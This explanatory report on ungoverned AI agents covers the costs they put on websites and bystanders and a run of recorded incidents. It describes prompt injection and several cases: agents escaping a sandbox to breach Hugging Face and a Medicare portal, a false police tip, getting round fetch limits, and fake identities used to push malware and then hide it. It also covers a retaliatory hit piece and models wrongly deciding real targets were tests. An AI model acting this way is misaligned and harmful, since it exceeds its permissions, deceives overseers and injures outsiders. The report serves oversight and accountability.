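# Ungoverned AI agents and the risks they impose on platforms and other people

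## What is an ungoverned AI agent, and who else does it affect?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also go to the hotel's website, fill in the form and pay. By late 2026, millions of people had access to an agent. Much of what these agents do involves something that belongs to somebody else, such as a company's website, a stranger's inbox or a seller's stock of rooms.

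An ungoverned AI agent has no effective guardrails (limits on what it does), or none that outsiders can check, and outsiders can't readily hold anyone to account for its actions. When such an agent goes wrong, or just works wastefully, some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to it.

### One errand and the people in it

Suppose a teacher in Ohio asks an agent to arrange four nights in Lisbon for under $900. This is an ordinary use. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* includes travel arrangements in its list of tasks, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rival product that books, buys and negotiates for its user.

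*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and a tool is any program the agent can call, such as a web search or a calendar. When the teacher's message arrives, the software around the model gathers her request, the earlier conversation, any stored preferences and a description of the available tools, and sends them to the model as text. The model outputs a request to run one tool, say a search for Lisbon guesthouses in May. The software runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the job is done or the software reaches its limit on steps.

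*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The model only produces output, which the harness turns into clicks and payments on the booking site, so someone can add a check between the output and the action.

The teacher is the *user*, the person the agent acts for. The company that made the model is the *developer*. Whoever runs the agent is the *operator*, which could be a company, or the teacher herself if she has installed agent software on her own laptop. The booking site is a *platform*. If the agent writes to a guesthouse owner to ask for a discount, the owner becomes a *counterparty*, someone who deals directly with the agent, quite possibly without knowing it. If the agent reserves rooms at six guesthouses, all with free cancellation, while it compares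 them, another traveller who finds one of those rooms taken and never learns why is a *bystander*.

The teacher has *delegated* to the agent, giving it limited authority to act in her name. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare this with hiring a broker or a real estate agent, who works from incomplete information and may not do quite what the client would have wanted. They also say that the people on the other side need to know which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorized it, to do what, and for how long. A guesthouse owner reading a polite request for 15% off cannot answer any of these questions from the message alone.

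### Hosted agents and local agents

A *hosted agent* runs on its operator's servers. Meta launched one, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) markets it as a personal agent for everyone. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser and storage, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents called dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps, and looks for useful things to do when it has no assigned task, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). Each company both develops and operates its agents.

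A *local agent* runs on the user's own device. The best known is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as open source, so anyone may download, run and alter it. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the security risks of AI assistants like OpenClaw* describes it as an assistant that runs around the clock, executes commands on the user's machine, and connects to WhatsApp and Telegram. Users extend it with "skills", which are third-party packages of instructions and sometimes code. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces offering over a million skills.

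If the teacher installs OpenClaw, she is both user and operator. The developer is typically still an outside company, because the software needs a model and usually reaches one over the internet with an access key she supplies. OpenClaw's maintainers write the harness, but they don't run her copy and may never know it exists.

The two types overlap. With permission, a dot can work directly on its owner's laptop, and an OpenClaw user can run the agent on a rented server. "Hosted" and "local" describe where the software runs, and an agent of either type can be careful or reckless.

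Adoption has been fast, though the figures measure different things. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Fewer people actively use Muse. Internal data from some weeks after the launch, published in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, show that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. OpenAI first offered dots to its Pro and Business Premium subscribers, then extended them to the $20-a-month Plus tier on December 2 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

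People usually measure OpenClaw's popularity by its stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The project had passed 360,000 stars by May 2026, and Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. But stars are bookmarks, and many people star software they never run, while others run it without starring it. The number of working copies could therefore be well above or well below 360,000.

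### What the booking site can see

A website learns little about any visitor. Each request comes from a network address and includes a line of text meant to identify the visiting software. That text proves nothing, because whoever writes the software can set it to anything. If the visitor has logged in, the site also knows the account.

A hosted agent browsing from a company's cloud will usually connect from a data-centre IP address. The site can look up who holds that address, complain to them, or block the whole range. It may learn more if the agent uses an official connection, which normally identifies the company whose product is calling. Sheasha writes that Meta worked with each service provider on Muse's initial set of connectors. But Muse can also write its own connectors for other services, with which Meta may have no such arrangement.

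A local agent on the teacher's laptop uses her home internet connection and perhaps her own browser, already logged in to her account, so its activity looks like hers to the booking site. Unusually fast clicks or activity at all hours may suggest that a program is at work, but a program that slows down and takes breaks can avoid giving these clues. The same is true of a dot when it works on its owner's laptop.

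In both cases, the site's operator doesn't know what the user told the agent to do, what the agent may do without asking, or whether anything checks the model's output before the agent clicks "confirm."

### Guardrails inside and outside the model

Developers train some guardrails into the model itself. One important target of this training is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a fake guesthouse listing might contain a hidden line telling visiting agents to send the attacker the user's email password. Sheasha says Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of such attacks. Training makes the model less likely to comply but doesn't guarantee that it won't, and Sheasha concedes that any agent of this kind "will still make mistakes".

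Operators also write rules for the agent in plain language, such as "don't spend over $900" or "don't obey instructions found on web pages." These rules are weaker than they look. Pirch and colleagues point out that in OpenClaw-style agents such text only steers the model, with nothing else to enforce it, and that later text can override it.

Guardrails outside the model don't depend on the model behaving well. Muse's harness runs in an isolated compartment and never handles the user's real passwords, so if the planted line in the listing fools the model, the agent has no real password to send. All the harness's traffic with the outside world passes through Sentinel, a component the agent cannot override. Separate models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes comparable layers for dots, including rules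 users set for what a dot may do on its own. Riley adds that actions that could touch the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review, that a monitoring system can pause or stop an agent, and that a dot working without an assigned task has read-only access to the owner's apps.

These are the companies' own accounts of their products, and they don't show that the protections work. Outsiders have tested the OpenClaw family, with poor results. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three related agents, two of them designed with security as a main aim. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, so the teacher's instructions arrived together with the text of a stranger's web page. All four also enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege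 level as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part could also get around the restrictions.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, argue that such agents are insecure by default because one loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, installable extensions and privileged access to the computer. Both studies date from the first half of 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security among the areas a major update changed in September, so some of the specific vulnerabilities may have been fixed. Pirch and colleagues think well-established techniques from operating systems could fix many of them, while other weaknesses are inherent in the design.

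### Ungoverned by degrees

An agent can fall short in three ways: its limits can be weak, outsiders can be unable to check them, and it can lack a reachable person who answers for what it does. In practice, an agent can have one of these shortfalls without the others.

Muse has substantial limits, according to Meta, and it's clear which company to contact if it misbehaves. It falls short on outside checking. Meta pays researchers up to $300,000 for reporting security flaws, which is a form of outside scrutiny, but that doesn't let a booking site confirm that the agent filling in its form has Sentinel switched on.

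A default copy of OpenClaw on a laptop does worse on all three counts. Its limits are weak, a platform can't see them, and the teacher, who is responsible for it, can be hard to find. A booking site where she has an account has her name, but the guesthouse owner may have only a message, and the traveller who lost the room has no information about her.

The same sort of software can be well governed if its operator makes the effort. OpenAI, for example, runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company, with sandboxing (confining a program so that it can reach only what it needs), automatic review of actions, and an identity for each agent.

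The setting also matters. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may control every agent in a system, or several organisations may share a marketplace under agreed rules. Agents may also meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority and the useful controls are increasingly outside the deploying organisation's reach. The Lisbon errand takes place on the open internet, so even a conscientious operator controls only its own side of the interaction.

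Komaitis and Chowdhury insist that people and organisations remain responsible for the goals they set for an AI agent and the permissions they grant it. They worry that an action may pass through so many agents, platforms and tools that someone could trace it and still find nobody who answers for it.

### Harm to the user and harm to everyone else

Most writing on agent security concerns harm to the agent's own user. An agent might delete the teacher's files, book the wrong month, or leak her passwords. HiddenLayer's list of dangers includes stolen credentials, hijacked accounts, and sabotage of the user's system. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, five of them critical. These problems are serious, but they harm the person who chose the agent. She will probably notice, and she can switch it off or buy a better one. Sellers also have a reason to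 fix these problems, because they lose customers who are harmed.

Harm to others lacks that feedback. Economists call it an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor are paid for it. Suppose the teacher's agent checks 40 guesthouse pages every ten minutes for a week, in case a price drops. That comes to 40,320 page loads for one booking. The sites pay for the servers that handle these requests, and she pays them nothing extra. If the agent saves her $30, she will consider it excellent. Reserving the six rooms is also free for her, but it costs the owners money and keeps the rooms from other people who wanted them. Hard bargaining isn't an externality in itself, because an owner who gets a request for 15% off can say no.

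The two kinds of harm often occur together. An inbox contains other people's messages, so when an attacker tricks an agent into leaking the teacher's email, her friends and students lose their privacy too. A hijacked agent can also write to everyone in her address book under her name. Protecting the user therefore protects some outsiders, and a few safeguards are meant to protect outsiders directly. Sheasha says the models that inspect Muse's traffic also screen for "frontier risk", a term for the severe dangers of the most capable models.

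But that protection has gaps. An agent could keep the teacher's passwords safe, stay under her $900 limit, and ask for her approval before paying, yet still load those 40,320 pages and tie up the six rooms without her seeing anything wrong.

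## What does an agent cost the websites and services it uses?

The most obvious cost is server time, as with the teacher's 40,320 page loads, but there are others. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) gives the fullest list, with 14 problems that agents create for websites. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. More than 20% of the web uses it, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

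Websites use computing power to serve agents. Not knowing whom an agent acts for leads to disputed orders, fraud-check errors and misused passwords. A site funded by advertising also earns little or nothing when an agent reads its pages instead of a person. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports Cloudflare's argument that websites bear nearly all of these costs. The user shares the damage when an order goes wrong or a thief gets into an account. The agent's operator mostly pays for its own computing.

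Cloudflare sells the remedies it recommends. Its November post describes three controls that customers could switch on the same week. The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet, Cloudflare's ready to cash in* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, on plans to charge agents "fractions of a penny for every request". The company therefore gains if site owners think the problem is large. Most of the mechanisms on its list are easy to follow and hard to dispute, but its financial interest is a good reason to look elsewhere for the size of the problem.

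### How many visitors are agents?

The traffic figures people usually quote come from Cloudflare. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) says more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, and The Stack gives a figure of 60.5%. Weiss and colleagues present the 50% mark as a threshold for "agent traffic", which is misleading because the figure covers every kind of bot, including search-engine crawlers, scrapers and attack tools. It also counts only requests for web pages, so it leaves out streaming, gaming, apps and email, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out.

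AI accounts for a much smaller share. AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025. In September 2026 the data company 51Degrees put them at 13% of all web traffic (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). The two companies measure different things, so these figures don't show that AI traffic tripled. Both figures also include crawlers, which copy pages in bulk rather than carry out a task for a user.

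In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted agents separately from other bots. The sample was 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days to November 28, and included only those whose software runs JavaScript, as a real browser does. Bots made up 44% of them. Agents browsing on a person's behalf, such as Muse and dots, made up 0.2%, or about one in 300 visitors excluding other bots. Packer's detection service has only a few dozen customers, and people who sign up for bot detection tend to have a bot problem. However, Packer sells agent detection, and finding so few agents does little to help sell it.

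Other vendors' data show a similar pattern. DataDome, a bot-protection company, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers sent about half of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Agents working through a browser, the category that matches this report's subject, sent 58.2 million requests in September, roughly 0.7% of the quarter's average monthly total.

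Agent traffic has grown very fast, though. DataDome's September figure was up from 12.5 million in August. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports a finding by HUMAN Security, another detection company, that agent requests to the sites it protects rose 2.6 times between September and October, with Muse sending 59% of October's total. If that pace continued, agents would outnumber Packer's human visitors in about six months. But October was the first full month for both Muse and dots, and launch months are a poor guide to later growth. Packer also cautions against this kind of projection. In its November post, Cloudflare suggests that agents may overtake human browsing "in the near future", but gives no date or current figure.

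All of these counts can miss agents that work in a user's own browser, so 0.2% is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

### Load from visitors that never tire

Site owners size their servers for human visitors, who open a few tabs at a time, lose interest and sleep at night. An agent can open 40 pages at once and work all night. When a site slows down, some people give up, which eases the strain, but an agent can wait through delays that no person would tolerate and try again.

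In the Lisbon example, one customer's agent loads each guesthouse page 1,008 times in a week. If a thousand people's agents watch the same popular guesthouse, its page gets about a million loads a week, or 1.7 every second. A large booking company would barely notice this traffic, but a small guesthouse on a cheap hosting plan might, especially if every load triggers a new search for available rooms. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* lists hosting, bandwidth, and fees for exceeding a hosting plan's limits as costs that bot traffic can bring.

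Much of this work is wasted. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, another Cloudflare post, that even well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. They note that this waste costs the agent's operator money as well as the site. The operator therefore has some reason to reduce it, but doesn't see the site's costs.

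For now, crawlers create far more load than personal agents do. DataDome counted 29.1 million requests from Muse in its first 12 days of full availability, or about 28 a second across all of DataDome's customers. The two Meta crawlers averaged about 1,560 a second over the quarter. Site owners' complaints about AI load in late 2026 are therefore probably about crawlers. However, these averages can hide short surges in traffic on a small site, and Pogorelec notes that AI traffic grew so much during the quarter that capacity plans based on the previous quarter's averages were already out of date.

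### Orders that nobody admits to placing

When a cardholder tells her bank that she didn't authorise a payment, the bank can reverse it and take the money back from the seller, which is called a *chargeback*. The seller may also owe a fee, and loses any goods already shipped. To dispute the chargeback, the seller has to show that the cardholder placed the order, typically by pointing to a familiar device, address or account.

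Suppose the teacher's agent books four non-refundable nights in March instead of May. She tells the bank that she never asked for March, and the guesthouse owner replies that the order came with her card and login. Both are telling the truth, but the only record that could settle the dispute is her instruction to the agent, which the guesthouse never sees. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* reports that merchants struggle to tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot, to find out whether a known customer is behind it, and to learn what that customer told it to do.

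If the bank sides with the teacher, the guesthouse pays for a mistake it had no part in; otherwise, the teacher pays. The operator, whose software confused two months, isn't a party to the card dispute. Dishonest buyers who regret a purchase can also blame the agent, and the seller has no easy way to check whether they're telling the truth.

The traffic data only show how often agents reach checkout. In HUMAN's October sample, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% went to checkout, though checkout requests roughly doubled that month. Packer cites a much higher number from the analytics tool Microsoft Clarity, which found that 25% of agent sessions reached checkout and 20% submitted a form. The two checkout figures conflict less than they seem to, because a session contains many requests. If a quarter of sessions include one checkout request and the average session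 contains 13 requests, then 1.9% of requests go to checkout. Neither company counted completed or disputed orders, so the size of this cost is unknown.

### Fraud checks that look for a human

Many sites try to catch thieves by checking whether the visitor behaves like the account's owner. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* lists the assumptions behind these checks. An "impossible travel" alarm goes off when one account appears in two places too far apart for a person to have made the trip. Device fingerprinting relies on each device having one user. Rate limits are based on human clicking speed, and behavioural checks compare mouse movements and typing rhythm with a human's.

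A hosted agent can fail all of these while doing exactly what its user asked. The teacher logs in from Ohio at nine o'clock, and two minutes later her agent logs in from a data centre in another state. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, which a thief with a list of stolen passwords might also use.

The site's owner must then choose between strict checks, which turn away real customers, and looser ones, which help the thief. Checking only at the start of a visit doesn't help much either, because a person may browse a shop and then have an agent complete the purchase. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, found that visits often switch from human to agent and back, and that suspicious behaviour often starts mid-visit, where a single check would miss it. Their data come from a Cloudflare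 product that monitors the whole visit, which they also recommend buying.

This problem only affects sites that have working checks, and most don't. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through.

### Passwords in other hands

A password can't limit an agent to one task. The teacher may want her agent only to look up her loyalty points, but with her password it can also get to her saved cards and home address, and close the account. The site lets the agent in because the password is correct, and has no record of which actions she allowed.

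If the agent then does something she didn't want, or a thief has hijacked it, the site's records show a normal login. The user suffers first because it's her account, but the site pays for the support call, the refund and the investigation. Its staff may not be able to tell whether the cause was theft, a software error or a change of mind. If an operator stores its users' passwords, one break-in could also expose accounts on thousands of unrelated sites. Meta aims to reduce this risk by keeping real passwords away from Muse's harness.

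DataDome found that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. In its Muse sample, 8.9% of requests reached sensitive pages, which include logins, payments, shopping carts and forms. Most of those requests were to forms, and by DataDome's ratios, logins made up slightly under 1% of all Muse requests. A login request is innocent if the user asked for it, so these numbers measure how much AI traffic reaches sensitive pages, not how much of it is abusive.

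### Pages read without an advertisement seen

A travel blogger who reviews Lisbon guesthouses may earn money when readers see or click the ads beside the reviews. The teacher's agent reads ten reviews and gives her a two-line summary. She never visits the blog, so she doesn't see the ads, and the agent has no use for what they sell. If the agent's browser loads an ad, the advertiser may pay for it even though no person saw it.

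One way to judge whether an agent's visit harms a site is to compare the site's position before and after. The 1,008 page loads increase the guesthouse's server bill, and the chargeback takes away money it had earned. The missed ad leaves the blogger roughly where she started, minus the tiny cost of serving a page. She has lost income she hoped for, but readers have never owed a website their attention, and they can look away or install an ad blocker.

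It's also hard to see who is wronged by lost sales, though owners have good reason to dislike them. When an agent compares 40 guesthouses and picks the $210 room, the owner of the $240 room loses a booking to ordinary competition. A site may also lose the chance to promote an airport transfer or a room upgrade.

Cloudflare's post uses a different standard, which it calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this principle, an intermediary such as an agent should leave intact both the business relationship between user and site and everyone's security duties. The security requirement is reasonable, but the business requirement goes much further, because it would protect the way a site now makes money even when people change how they read. Travellers have long used human agents and assistants, and nobody expected them to pass on the advertisements they saw.

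A better argument for the blogger is that millions of unseen ads could leave the public with less to read, even though a single one wrongs nobody. Ads pay for the reviews, so if enough readers send agents, the reviews stop and the agents have nothing to read. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site has fallen by as much as 40% in under a year. The likelier cause is people getting answers from chatbots and AI search, since personal agents were barely on the market, but a publisher would lose income in the same way if readers sent agents instead.

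### What other people end up paying

Everyone who uses the Muse agent reaches a ticket site from Meta's cloud. If one user hoards concert tickets, the site's simplest defence is to block Muse or its addresses, but then several million other people lose access through it. Cloudflare now offers its customers a way to act against a single account behind a shared agent. Sites without a similar tool must either block all Muse users or tolerate the hoarder.

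Bot checks take time from people who have never used an agent. Cloudflare's "verify you are human" checks appeared 2.14 billion times a day in 2023 and 5.35 billion times a day in 2025. *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, puts the latest count at 7.67 billion a day. If only one in ten of these took a real person five seconds, they would still use up about 120 years of human time every day. Personal agents can't have caused most of this, because the rise from 2023 to 2025 came before Muse and dots existed. The paper attributes that rise to bot attacks and the extra security that organisations bought in response. However, agents that are hard to tell from attackers give site owners a reason to add more checks.

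Some countermeasures could also harm honest users of agents. Lee and Elmore describe an upcoming Cloudflare option that feeds unwanted bots false content, such as made-up prices or stock levels. It is meant for malicious bots, but bot detection is sometimes wrong. If a booking site mistook the teacher's agent for a scraper, she could plan her trip around a room rate that doesn't exist.

Sites could also respond by blocking all anonymous visitors. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes a Cloudflare prediction that, without a better way to vet visitors, sites will start requiring an account before showing any content. Everyone, including people who do all their own browsing, would then lose free, ad-supported articles that they can read without logging in.

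## What recorded harm have agents done to others?

Most well-documented cases of agents harming outsiders date from 2026. Most also happened while AI companies or a government institute were testing or training models, rather than while a customer was using a product like Muse. One likely reason is that these organisations keep detailed logs and can search them months later, whereas someone running OpenClaw at home may keep few records and has nobody to report to.

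### A breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government server.

The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used these commands to read parts of internal program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file.

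*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent got both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Patients therefore probably lost nothing. The burden fell on Services Australia, whose staff had to confirm the flaw, investigate overnight and repair the system. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

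OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and his office hearing about it, and the government accounts for the rest.

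The agent had taken little, but the delay still mattered. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw in mid-September, so it had probably been open all summer for anyone else to find.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems while looking for the answers to a test.

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their assigned problems.

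Between July 10 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face by combining flaws in its systems with login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site, obtained some of the company's own credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. The users whose credentials they took had no connection to OpenAI or to the test.

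Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, called in outside specialists and went to the police. They also recommended that users change their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which meant a little extra work for a very large number of people.

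Hugging Face staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running with OpenAI's usual safeguards off.

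When Hugging Face published its account, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the agents first got data out of its production systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI didn't know what had happened until after the attack was contained.

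OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to odd network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package service as an improvised message board. Staff saw no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were on the open internet again the next day.

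### A false tip about a murder

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on July 18. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Claude filled in the form, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

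This could have happened because the obvious example task for a page with a tip form is to send in a tip, and the instructions apparently didn't distinguish forms that are safe to practise on from forms that real people read.

The submission did almost no direct harm. The police found it in the site's records, already marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But a tip line is only useful if investigators can take tips seriously, and a few hundred plausible fakes would waste a lot of their time. The department said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic told the police about the submission on October 7, 81 days after it was made, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

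Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judges the real-world impact to have been "minimal". It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request, which makes its judgement hard for others to check.

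### Tests that turned out to be real

Anthropic considers those cases much less serious than four earlier ones, which it examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other people's systems.

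In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties with no connection to the test installed it, and that the model used it to get into a real security vendor's systems.

Claude had some excuse here that it lacked in Philadelphia, because its instructions were false, but that didn't help the people who installed the package. The wait for news was also longer. Anthropic didn't discover one January 2026 incident until August, so it couldn't have told the people affected for at least six months.

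### The maintainer who refused malicious code

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave agents a hacking challenge. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so it could measure the most the models could do.

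According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Changes to such projects must be accepted by maintainers, who are often volunteers. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

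*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the maintainer refused, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair," then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. In another public message, the agent offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

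AISI found no resulting harm, though this finding leaves out the time people spent dealing with fake colleagues and hostile code. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

These people were notified much sooner than the Australians were. The agents acted between July 25 and 28. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, the site where most of this took place, before publishing its report on August 4. The two organisations worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted.

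In its first report, AISI could not determine whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

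This makes "the model thought it was a test" a weak defence. The model may have believed this partly because it was convenient, and the belief does not protect the person affected by its actions. AISI (2026) concluded in its October follow-up that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

The case that best fits the description "ungoverned" happened outside the laboratory. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project wanted a human who understood each change and had set this task aside for newcomers.

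The agent then looked into Shambaugh's history and published a blog post attacking him by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI and speculating that he felt threatened. Shambaugh described the incident in his own post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator later contacted him anonymously and said that the agent was meant to contribute to scientific software and that nobody had told it to write the attack.

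The agent had posted a link to its article in the project's public discussion, so Shambaugh didn't have to wait for someone to tell him about it, but he had no one to complain to. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, eventually came forward under their own names. A false or malicious post can also stay in search results for years, and an employer might find it without knowing that a program wrote it.

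This is one operator's claim about one agent. Shambaugh could not confirm that the operator hadn't asked for the post, which harmed him equally either way.

### People in somebody else's agent's memory

An agent can also affect people without contacting them. Suppose the teacher asks Muse to plan a birthday dinner for her sister. To do this well, the agent should remember that her sister is recovering from surgery, can't eat nuts and has just separated from her husband. The teacher may be happy for Meta's software to store all this, but her sister has never used Muse and may not know it exists.

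Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse may build this kind of memory of users' friends, family and contacts, and says that people have no way to opt out. According to the article, 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory. Far fewer people use Muse now, but each user knows many non-users, so Muse's memory could describe many more people than chose to use it.

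The article describes a risk but doesn't document anyone losing a job or a friend because of it. Human assistants also remember things about their employers' relatives, but each works for one household, while Meta runs Muse for millions of people. If five of the sister's friends use it, Meta's servers could hold five partial accounts of her life. Whether anyone combines them depends on Meta's design and policies, which she never agreed to and has no obvious way to inspect.

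Unlike the police or Services Australia, the sister may never hear anything. An agent that saves an ordinary entry to its memory is working as intended, so the entry doesn't trigger an incident report.

### Refunds and suppliers in a simulated business

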